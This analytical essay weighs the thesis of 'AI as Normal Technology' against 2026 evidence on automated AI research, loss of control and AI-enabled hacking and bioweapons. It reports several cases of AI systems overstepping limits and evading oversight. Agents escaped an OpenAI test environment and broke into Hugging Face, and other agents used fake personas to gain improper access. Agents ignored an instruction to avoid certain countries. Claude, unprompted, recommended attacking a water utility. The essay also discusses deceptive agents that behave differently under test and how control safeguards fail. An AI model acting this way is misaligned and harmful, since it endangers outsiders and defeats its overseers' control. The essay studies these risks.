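AI had sped up the engineering but left the judgement to people, which by Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup. This is the best evidence so far for the account in "AI as Normal Technology" of how research gets stuck, but it is thin. The study covered only two questions, and the graders, who had spent months on their own answers, knew that an AI had written the papers. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and that this could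 have affected the study's design and interpretation. They released most of their records so that others could check the work.

Two findings fit the thesis less well. Before the experiment, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered that question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. That did not happen, so people who study AI closely had underestimated its engineering ability. The AI reviewers also raised many of the same objections as the human experts. If AI can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train AI to do better research. The experiment can't show whether AI is that reliable, because none of the papers the reviewers read was good.

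Narayanan and Kapoor announced the result in August 2026 under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The finding applies only to the models of mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues also concede that companies might speed up AI progress without automating open-ended research, if enough of the progress comes from improving things that a computer can score.

Chan and colleagues cite a more favorable result, in which an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference. Kirgis and colleagues distrust such tests, partly because papers are cheap to produce with AI, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. Human reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

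### What the companies report

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

A rise that fast is evidence against any claim that the automation of research must be slow, but it is much weaker evidence about the pace of AI progress. If the 26% were a share of research time, and AI did that part instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. AI also helps with the other 74%, so the true figure could be higher, but the index alone doesn't show that the pace of progress has doubled or come close to doubling. The amount of code is also a poor guide to that pace. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight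 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody claims that the company's models improved eight times as fast.

Evidence about judgement would be more informative. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers on choosing the next step in AI research. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. This seems to conflict with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed, though choosing a good next step is easier than noticing after three days that the whole project isn't working.

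Anthropic describes three possible futures, which The Decoder summarises. Progress might stall, which the company considers unlikely. AI might keep making research more efficient while people decide its direction, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI might take over its own development completely. Anthropic places itself in the second scenario, which would challenge the thesis without clearly refuting it, since people would still be in charge but institutions would have much less time to respond. It is unclear from the footnote in "AI as Normal Technology" whether this scenario would count as achieving self-improvement.

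In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. He said that people might lose control of this process, and urged the industry to leave its default path. Common Dreams reported that the statistician Will Fithian criticized Wang for not saying that Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming, and saw the people who control the technology as the danger.

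The AI Futures Project also changed direction that month. In 2025 it had moved its forecast dates later, but it then published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

Wang knows more about unreleased models than outsiders do, but he has a commercial interest in people believing they are powerful. His statement is a forecast and does not supply the missing numbers. Other forecasters have been more cautious. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that a key measure of AI progress would triple its pace by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Those forecasts predate most of the evidence in this section. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system capable of building its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

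### Superintelligence or one dangerous skill

Both camps usually argue about whether self-improvement would produce superintelligence. But it could also produce a system that is extraordinarily good at one dangerous task and ordinary at most others, and the external-bottleneck argument applies much less to such a system.

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to keep improving AI. AI research could therefore accelerate while AI made slow progress in management or medicine, where it would still lack real-world data. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, and expect it to appear in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check by itself. Chan and colleagues similarly contrast AI research, where an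 agent can quickly test whether a change worked, with biology, which may depend on slower and more expensive experiments.

"AI as Normal Technology" contrasts AlphaZero, which could practise without doing harm, with self-driving cars, which could not. By that reasoning, a dangerous skill that a system can practise inside a computer should improve as quickly as AlphaZero did. Breaking into computer systems is an obvious candidate, and the paper's authors have since admitted that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at it.

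AI that improves AI could also produce a dangerous skill more easily than superintelligence. To reach superintelligence, progress would have to keep accelerating, or at least continue for a long time, through one bottleneck after another. A short burst might be enough to make a system dangerous in one field. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts because AI will be better at improving some parts of its own development than others. Suppose that two parts of the process use equal amounts of computing, and AI reduces the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing. Efficiency doubles and then stalls, because the other part has not changed. A single doubling would fall short of an intelligence explosion, but at the wrong moment it could still make a model more capable than defenders had prepared for.

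"AI as Normal Technology" could therefore be right that self-improvement does not produce superintelligence and still be wrong about safety. A narrow system is not strong AGI, so it would not meet the condition under which the paper accepts that its thesis fails. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would not help much either, particularly if the company developed the system in secret. The footnote treats self-improvement as a threat to the whole thesis and does not cover this smaller and perhaps likelier failure.

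Chan and colleagues also point out that uneven progress would give society more time to prepare, if AI becomes superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes superhuman in general. In digital fields, defenders can use AI too, and might keep up with attackers. Even a generally superhuman system might not speed up other technologies much, because it would still need to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators.

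That reassurance depends on a gap remaining between narrow and broad skills. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a system good only at improving algorithms might close it, by discovering a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples and to keep learning while people use it. The AI Futures Project team has long expected something like this. It notes that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently it would have to learn to extract useful knowledge about people from them. Nobody has shown that such a method exists, but it would weaken the external-bottleneck argument more than faster coding could, because AI would need much less of the slow, real-world feedback that the argument relies on.

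## Whether autonomous agents can cause catastrophe before they are widely deployed

An AI company could lose control of an agent well before AI took over its research. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people give machines responsibility gradually and so would catch a dangerous agent early. They were answering the "paperclip maximizer" thought experiment, in which an AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources, including those that people need to survive. They said nobody would let a system near such resources until it had proved reliable at less important work. In their view, a system that took orders too literally, such as a robot sent out for paperclips, would fail at that stage.

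The authors called this gradual approach "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". A shop, for example, might let an agent draft replies to customers, then approve small refunds, and only much later manage the shop's bank account.

### What gradual trust depends on

Gradual trust is good at catching failures that happen fairly often. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in a fraction p of its tasks, and that what happens in one task does not affect the next. The chance of at least one dangerous act in n tasks is:

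P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the problem has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in each task, a trial of 500 tasks has a 39% chance of exposing it, and a trial of 3,000 tasks has a 95% chance. An organisation that tested patiently would probably find it.

The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a trial as it would with real power, but a deceptive agent would not. The authors answer that developers have advantages over such an agent, because they can examine its internal workings and use other AI systems to look for signs of deception.

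The amount of harm a failure causes during the trial also matters. In the example, a trial of 3,000 tasks would include three dangerous acts on average. The authors could treat these as harmless because they believed that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they concluded that people need not "fret as much about the speed of capability development".

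An agent can be dangerous even when its work is unimportant. Nobody relies on the result of a test, for example, but an agent that was good at hacking could still do serious damage during one if it could reach a hospital's computers. Giving agents more important work gradually therefore works only if developers limit what an agent can reach as carefully as they limit what they ask it to do.

Trust in an agent can also become outdated during a task. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticized OpenAI for judging its model's intentions only once, at the start of a test, although an agent can acquire new capabilities during a long task. He wants developers to reassess after each change what the agent can do, which tools it may use and whether it should continue.

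"AI as Normal Technology" had also predicted that market forces would keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. Market forces give a company a good reason to fix a product before selling it, but less reason to be careful while testing it internally.

"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) also discussed agents trained to maximise a single score. One such agent, in a boat-racing game, circled endlessly to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. The essay predicted that such agents would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also pursuing a score, but were effective enough to break into a real company.

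### How the authors' view of control changed

In April 2025, "AI as Normal Technology" argued that AI control did not need breakthroughs because engineers already had many methods, such as auditing a system before using it or having a simpler, more reliable AI system oversee a more capable one.

By September 2026, after loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were stressing that control was not a solved problem. In "AI as Normal Technology", they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI capabilities, given the right investments and policies.

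The authors could still defend their original claim, because research can be necessary without having to produce a breakthrough. They would have more trouble defending their September 2025 statement in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that control is not particularly hard, because they now call for so much new work on it.

Two of the errors that the authors corrected in September 2026 bear directly on agents. The authors had neglected the risks of development and testing, and they had trusted companies to take basic precautions. Each error made the other worse. Neglecting testing would have mattered less if companies had contained their agents properly. If products could do harm only after release, customers and regulators would have had more chance to stop a careless company.

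*AI as Normal Technology* also expresses less concern about races to develop AI than about races to deploy it. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, argue that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. The same pressure can affect testing, because a company that stops to build better safeguards may release its next model later than its rivals. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the attack exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy.

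### What went wrong at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI models, including one it had not released, when agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company did not notice for several days.

Some people on social media dismissed the attack as a marketing stunt. Platformer called that claim ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had hacked one of its partners, and law enforcement had become involved. The more serious dispute is over what kind of failure it was.

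Many people in AI safety see the Hugging Face incident as a failure of alignment. They expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly, and incidents to become more common and more damaging as agents become more capable. Scott Alexander of AI 2027 asked in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* whether a smarter version of the system would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff, hidden what it had done or resisted being turned off.

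Those are good questions, but they aren't evidence that the agents would have done any of it. Alexander also mentions Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. He places the July attack in the milder category.

Security specialists tend to blame the company. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares AI agents to badly behaved small children who don't know right from wrong. He thinks their owners, like parents, should set boundaries and be responsible if they fail to. The engineer Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the hack a problem of systems more than of alignment, and would rather see it described in the dry style of a plane crash report. The legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warns that self-serving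 hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

The Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) describes further incidents during tests of the two companies' systems by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that specialises in AI security. Agents created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies. Carelessness at one company therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and knowing about the danger is evidently not enough to prevent it.

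In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with security specialists that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they deny that companies can simply apply 30-year-old security practices to AI agents. They agree with the safety community that the problem is urgent, though they think extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment.

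| Reading | What went wrong | What to expect from more capable agents | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment failure | Agents acted against their developer's wishes | More frequent and more damaging incidents | Better alignment |
| Security negligence | The company skipped basic precautions | Few incidents if companies take precautions | Established security practice |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's synthesis | Alignment failed, and the company had not used known controls | Control can keep pace if people invest in it | Better control, company standards and liability |

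According to The Indian Express, the authors do not think these incidents show that humans are losing control of AI. The agents were still trying to complete their assigned tasks, people could intervene, and there was little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

#### Does it matter what the agents intended?

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, go further and call the idea of rogue AI contradictory, because it requires a machine with truly general intelligence that cannot see when its orders have become absurd. They argue that people can step back from a plan that keeps failing and ask whether it still makes sense, while language models can only continue the plan. On this view, what looks like rebellion is a limit on how general the models are.

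This account of language models may be correct, but it offers little protection, because a system that cannot question its orders could do great damage if it were good enough at carrying them out. The account also undermines the gradual-trust argument, in which a system that lacks common sense fails early. An agent with uneven abilities could lack common sense and still be an excellent hacker.

Words such as "rogue" can also affect who is blamed. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that companies call AI autonomous when a failure is spectacular, but a mere tool when they can blame a user for an ordinary one. She calls this "responsibility laundering". Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for what their agents do, including during internal tests. A court could apply that rule without deciding whether an agent had intentions.

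### Whether control can keep pace

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who wrote AI 2027, expect control to fail as AI systems surpass humans. They still value it while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. In their scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. They also accept that control might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable or independent.

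They explain their doubts with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides the world's hackers into the Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, and everyone else. A good password will probably protect you from everyone else, but nothing will protect you from the Mossad. Ordinary cybersecurity assumes that you know who your friends are, that your enemies have limited resources, and that the law will still be in force after an attack. A hostile superintelligence could violate all these assumptions.

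Spy agencies care about loyalty as well as computer security, because even with excellent security the CIA has to worry that its employees are secretly working for Russia. The AI Futures Project team compares Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy to relying on encrypted web pages to protect you from the Mossad, and its own to making sure the Mossad doesn't want to kill you.

The comparison is a good argument for working on alignment, but a weaker one against control. Spy agencies vet their employees but also limit what each one can see, because they know some traitors will pass the vetting. An agent in a test also starts without the resources of a state. It has only what its developer gives it and what it manages to take, so control is most likely to work early on.

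#### What keeping pace would require

The formula for catching a bad agent also shows how hard it is to contain many of them. Suppose that safeguards stop all but one in 1,000 escape attempts. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one escape is 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the safeguards would have to stop all but about one in 100,000 attempts. If the number of attempts then grew tenfold, the safeguards' failure rate would have to fall tenfold to keep the risk the same, even if the agents became no cleverer.

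Developers can achieve very low failure rates by combining safeguards. If two safeguards each fail independently once in 1,000 attempts, both will fail only once in a million attempts. But a capable agent might look for a single way to defeat both, and agents that learned from each other's failures would succeed more often than once in a million attempts.

An OpenAI employee told TIME that models had escaped from test environments before, and that it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Saunders notes in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam* that this is one anonymous source in one outlet. If the employee is right, that is a strong argument against fixing security holes one at a time, but a weaker one against giving agents so little access that most holes would be of no use to them.

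Narayanan and Kapoor would need to show that well-built safeguards hold against agents that are trying hard to defeat them, that failures do not become more common as agents improve, and that companies use those safeguards when they are in a hurry. Their claim that known methods would have stopped the July attack is encouraging about the agents of 2026, but it is little evidence about later ones.

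The AI 2027 authors would need to show that more capable agents defeat controls that competent people have properly installed. The July attack is not evidence of this if OpenAI left out controls that would have worked. The Indian Express suggests that a stronger claim about loss of control would need evidence that agents had aims of their own, resisted shutdown or repeatedly defeated serious safeguards. Only the last is essential to the case against relying on control, because an agent could break through a safeguard simply to finish its assigned task.

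Neither side has this evidence yet, and experiments on today's agents may not show how superhuman ones would behave. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether superhuman agents are possible. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them, so they expect defenders to improve along with the agents. AI 2027 predicts that people will fall too far behind the agents to defend against them this way.

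### Losing control by degrees

A catastrophe might not require superhuman agents at all. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people can lose control by degrees, through AI behaviour "far below the level of superintelligence". They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things:

- People must be able to set goals and change them.
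- They need a working loop in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and act on it.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The different parts of their system must pursue compatible goals.

By this account, OpenAI's loop failed at sensing, since the company did not know for several days what its agents had done, though it could still act once it found out. Hugging Face had no part in the test but lost some control over its own systems. Chin and colleagues stress that one group can lose control while another keeps it, and that people can lose control without AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough to cause the loss.

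The definition is very broad. A long power cut could also stop people from achieving their goals, and Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control, as they define them, have long been possible. We need to know how bad a loss is and how long it lasts to separate a nuisance from a catastrophe. Chin and colleagues attribute a scheme based on severity and persistence to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible.

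A loss of control could be severe without being permanent. If an escaped agent shut down a region's hospitals or electricity for a week, many people could die even if its developer eventually stopped it. The agent would need a dangerous skill, access to something many people rely on, and enough time before anyone intervened, but it would not need to be strong AGI or have any aims beyond its assigned task.

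The agents in the July attack had the skill and some of the access. Narayanan and Kapoor say such agents are still far from causing serious harm, and none of the known incidents was a catastrophe. The attack is good evidence that agents can harm outsiders before release, but it doesn't show how much harm they could do.

*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's ideas to AI, treats loss of control as a gradual process rather than a single moment. It recommends tracing a failure back to the systems around it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on how companies run themselves. A gradual process also gives developers several chances to stop a problem from growing, as long as they notice it.

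### What the correction does to the thesis

The original case for safety in "AI as Normal Technology" relied on the premise that an agent would do its early learning somewhere harmless. The correction about development removes that premise. One could still say that risks arise at deployment by counting an internal test as a deployment, but deployment would then no longer be slow, because a company can start a test whenever it likes.

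A narrower premise, that an agent can harm only what it can reach, could replace the old one. Developers could then start with agents that can reach almost nothing and give them more access as they prove reliable. This would preserve much of the gradual-trust argument and support the paper's emphasis on control. Downstream defences would still help, since a hospital with secure computers is better protected against both criminals and escaped agents.

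But the repaired argument relies on far fewer people. Managers, doctors and a regulator can each keep a hospital from adopting an AI system, whereas usually only the company itself can decide not to test a new model on its own computers. The speed of AI development also matters more than the authors thought in 2025, since each new model could be dangerous inside a company before anyone outside has had time to prepare.

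This does not affect the authors' argument about jobs, which rests on how slowly organisations change. Their thesis on safety, however, now depends heavily on a few companies doing what the authors expected them to be doing already, an expectation they admit was wrong. Liability would give those companies a reason to improve, but that incentive is weakest for the largest disasters, because no company can pay for more damage than it is worth. To prevent those disasters, governments would need standards that companies must meet before a test begins, and inspectors who can check that they have met them.

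## Whether a few people could cause mass harm without broad adoption

Stricter standards for AI companies would do little about people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that neither alignment nor control helps against malicious users. A criminal who runs a model on their own computer can remove its safeguards.

Slow diffusion limits harms that require many users, but an attacker needs only one capable model and a target. "AI as Normal Technology" therefore proposes countering misuse downstream, at the point of attack, for example by patching software or screening orders, rather than by limiting the AI model.

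### Defence at the point of attack

The idea predates "AI as Normal Technology". In their March 2024 essay "AI safety is not a model property", Narayanan and Kapoor compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

"AI as Normal Technology," an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses phishing as its main example of misuse. In phishing, an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into giving away a password or other access. An attacker might use AI to read social media profiles, pick out employees who reveal personal details and write a message to each of them. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. Their purpose is clear only from the attacker's own program, which links the steps together and which the model has no access to.

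"AI as Normal Technology" relies on email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which defenders developed over decades against human fraudsters. The paper still treats training models to refuse harmful requests as somewhat useful, because refusals deter casual attackers.

AI has already weakened one of these defences, training staff to spot phishing emails. Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official, said at a discussion covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026) that a year earlier a careful reader could still spot these emails by their spelling mistakes and odd English, but that those signs had gone. Browsers that block malicious websites are less affected, because the blocking does not depend on how well the email was written.

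The phishing example holds up fairly well, but phishing is an easier case for downstream defence. A filter that stops 99% of fraudulent emails is a good filter, because each email that gets through usually harms one person or one company, and the filter's makers can learn from it. Downstream defence is much harder when a single successful attack could kill thousands of people.

### What the authors got wrong about hacking

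In AI as Normal Technology, the authors admit that they underplayed uneven capability, or "jaggedness". This matters most for hacking, where an AI system could find security flaws that experts had missed for years and still be useless at planning an office move. Slow feedback held back self-driving cars, but an AI system can attack a copy of a program thousands of times without hurting anyone and learn almost at once whether each attack worked.

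In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding software flaws that only selected companies could use it, to check their own software. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier saw an essential truth in this but pointed out that Anthropic did not seem to have the computing resources for a general release. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already generally available, was about as capable. The company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

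Keeping one model private therefore gave defenders little extra time. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026) explains that the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict AI's offensive abilities to benign users. Open-weight models have closed much of the gap with the best private ones, which fits the authors' estimate of a few months at most.

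### The race between patches and attacks

In 2025, the authors expected AI that finds security flaws to help defenders more than attackers, "unless this offense-defense balance changes". Defenders can examine their own software first and fix what they find. Google, for example, had added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. By September 2026, the authors thought it plausible that more capable agents would change this balance. They were not certain, but saw enough evidence to call for urgent action.

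There is good evidence that AI helps defenders. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and fixed them, so attackers cannot use them against up-to-date copies. Joshua Saxe, who used to run Meta's tests of AI hacking ability, argued in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that AI had so far favoured defenders because it helped them fix bugs in bulk and monitored networks better than people can. Schneier also expects defenders to come out ahead in the long run, as AI learns to write more secure software, but he expects the short term to be more dangerous. Some systems cannot be patched, many owners do not install patches, and finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it.

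Mozilla is also unusually well placed to fix its own product. The investor Greenfield Growth describes a programme that had reported 530 serious bugs to the maintainers of the affected software. By its May update, they had patched 75, about one in seven. Some of the delay was normal, but some maintainers had asked the programme to slow down because they could not keep up.

AI can give attackers an advantage just by making them faster. Suppose that every 30 days, owners patch half of the machines that are still vulnerable. After t days, the share of the originally vulnerable machines that are still exposed is 2^(−t/30).

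| Time attackers need to prepare | Machines still exposed |
| --- | --- |
| 60 days | 25% |
| 30 days | 50% |
| 14 days | 72% |
| 4 days | 91% |

Attackers who cut their preparation from 30 days to four would find almost twice as many vulnerable machines, even if they were no better at breaking in. To bring the share of vulnerable machines back to 50%, defenders would have to patch seven and a half times as fast.

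*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one person used a cheap open-weight model to run a few hundred AI agents against a print-management system used by schools and offices. The agents exploited bugs that had become public four days earlier. They went from an empty workspace to their first break-in in under four hours, and when the main campaign began the next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, and half of the victims were schools. The agents did not follow an instruction to avoid 28 countries.

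Ezra and Zhang wrote this for a venture capital firm's newsletter, and GreyNoise sells security products, so neither source is disinterested. Still, the campaign shows that one person can attack hundreds of organisations without waiting for others to adopt AI, though it isn't evidence that such a person could cause mass casualties.

#### Defenders have to wait for diffusion

If the theory of diffusion in "AI as Normal Technology" is right, defensive AI will spread slowly through the organisations that most need it. An attacker can start using a new model in an afternoon, but a hospital that wants AI to repair its computers has to choose a product, test it and decide who is responsible if a repair breaks something.

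Security practitioners describe the same problem. After an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI would help attackers more than defenders, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders, UK official warns* that approvals and the fear of causing an outage hold defenders back. He suggested that organisations approve small, reversible repairs in advance. He added that attackers also have to restrain their agents, because an agent that contacts the wrong target could expose its operator to arrest. That risk should deter a thief more than it deters someone who expects to die for a cause.

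Someone also has to do the repairs. Martin (2026), in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, agrees with the criticism that a letter from 100 companies calling for stronger cyber defence says little about how to do the work or who should do it. As an incentive, Knake has proposed protecting software companies from liability if they have taken basic steps, such as using the latest secure version of an open-source package, and making companies that have not taken them pay for the harm.

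### Breaking in and making money

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that better hacking tools might not lead to a matching rise in crime, because most cybercriminals use surprisingly little technology and are limited by the difficulty of turning a break-in into money.

The 2016 attack on Uber supports this. Sanabria's *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (2026) reports that two criminals hired a programmer whose script found more than 100,000 working sets of stolen login details. They ranked the organisations they could now access by popularity and started with Uber, but had time to use only one other set before the police arrested them. Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools* reports research that casts doubt on whether AI has already given criminals a major advantage. The more immediate risk may be companies that install insecure AI systems of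 their own.

But the Uber thieves ran out of time, and AI agents could have worked through the rest of the list for them. Daily Maverick's *The economics of hacking no longer favour security systems* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a controller in a hospital basement that runs the heating and alarms. It has been on the open internet for 15 years with its original password, and nobody has attacked it because skilled hackers had better uses for their time. If agents make attacks much easier, criminals can go after victims who were never worth the effort. They would still have to get the money past banks and the police, and this obstacle is the part of the argument in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI threatens least.

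Criminals seem to be using AI for more difficult work. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted* reports that two thirds had used AI to write malware. Over the year, they used AI less for phishing and more for what attackers do once they are inside a network, such as finding valid accounts. The least skilled used about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. These figures cover only the people Anthropic caught, and the company warns that the number of techniques is a poor measure of danger. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), researchers said that the barriers keeping criminals from AI, including high costs and little reason to change their methods, were starting to fall.

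For mass harm, the larger problem is that the need to make money from an attack limits only people who want money. Someone who wants to cut off a city's water does not need to collect a ransom. The security company ThreatDown (2026) describes an attacker who knew nothing about industrial control systems but used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including a water utility in Monterrey. Without being asked, Claude found a way into the management software for the utility's control system, identified the system as critical infrastructure and recommended attacking it. It is worrying that Claude picked out this target, but the attempt failed and the utility's water kept running.

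### The worm of 1988

The authors call the Morris worm a good analogy for the worst case of what might be about to happen. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his in November 1988. Kelty (2010) explains in *The Morris Worm* that Morris meant it to be undetectable, but a design flaw made it produce far more copies than he expected. The copies overloaded the infected computers, so people noticed the worm immediately and repaired the flaws it had used.

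The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* puts the damage at 10% of the machines on the internet and argues that the accident helped institutions prepare for deliberate attacks. Its authors hope AI accidents will help in a similar way, because they think visible failures give society time to react.

The analogy is more worrying than the good outcome in 1988 suggests, because much of that outcome was luck. One student's worm reached a tenth of the internet, and users escaped worse harm because he made a mistake and had not written the worm to destroy anything. An attacker who wanted to cause damage would try to avoid that mistake. Hospitals, banks and water companies also depend on the internet now, which they did not in 1988.

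Repairing the flaws might not be enough either. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm that used AI to work out how to attack each machine it reached on a laboratory network, and ran that AI on computers it had already taken over. Patching stopped the Morris worm because it relied on a few fixed flaws, but a worm that looked for a new way into every machine could keep spreading after any one flaw was patched. The laboratory network had no security team watching it, so the experiment shows that such a worm is possible, but not how far it would spread.

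### From software to pathogens

The authors apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that the risk is real and that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online. They also argue that the defences needed against existing bioterrorism, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, will work against terrorists who use AI. AI can also improve the systems that screen for dangerous genetic sequences.

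This is a good argument about which defences to build, but it doesn't show how strong they need to be. If AI led ten times as many people to make a serious attempt, the share that screening misses would have to fall to a tenth of its previous level to keep the danger the same. AI could therefore make existing defences too weak even if they are still the right kind.

Biological attacks are easier to prevent than cyberattacks in one respect, because the attacker needs physical materials that suppliers can refuse to sell. They are harder to respond to, however. Mozilla can send a fix to millions of browsers in days, but there is no comparable way to protect millions of people.

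| Attack | Main protection | How quickly defenders can improve it | What one success could cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing email | Filters and browsers | Hours or days | Usually one account or one company |
| Attack on software | Patches and monitoring | Days for well-kept software, never for some old systems | One machine or, with a worm, a large part of the internet |
| Contagious pathogen | Screening before release, vaccines after it | Months or years | An epidemic |

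#### What AI adds to a novice's ability

The critics' case depends on the difference between wanting to do harm and being able to. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier points out that many virus researchers know how to create a bioweapon and that any doctor could tell you how to poison someone. He thinks murderous doctors are rare because the long training that teaches the skill also teaches a moral code. AI could provide the skill without the training. He does not expect companies' safeguards to prevent this for long, because people will be able to run smaller open models themselves.

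Suppose one person in a million wants to commit a massacre. A group of 10,000 trained specialists would probably include no such person, even if training made no difference to anyone's morals, but a group of 100 million people with a capable AI adviser would include about 100.

That calculation assumes that advice gives people the ability to cause mass harm, which is the weakest point in the argument. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI and some without. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people with AI and five without. The result fits the view in "AI as Normal Technology" that much practical knowledge is unwritten, so people cannot get it by reading a website or a chatbot's answers.

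The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect, though. So few people finished that a study of this size would fail to detect a true doubling of the success rate about three times in four. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

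In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic chose the threshold and assessed its own product, so outsiders have reason to want an independent check. Together with the trial, Anthropic's finding suggests that AI may help people with some training and equipment, who are fewer but start much closer to success, before it helps complete beginners.

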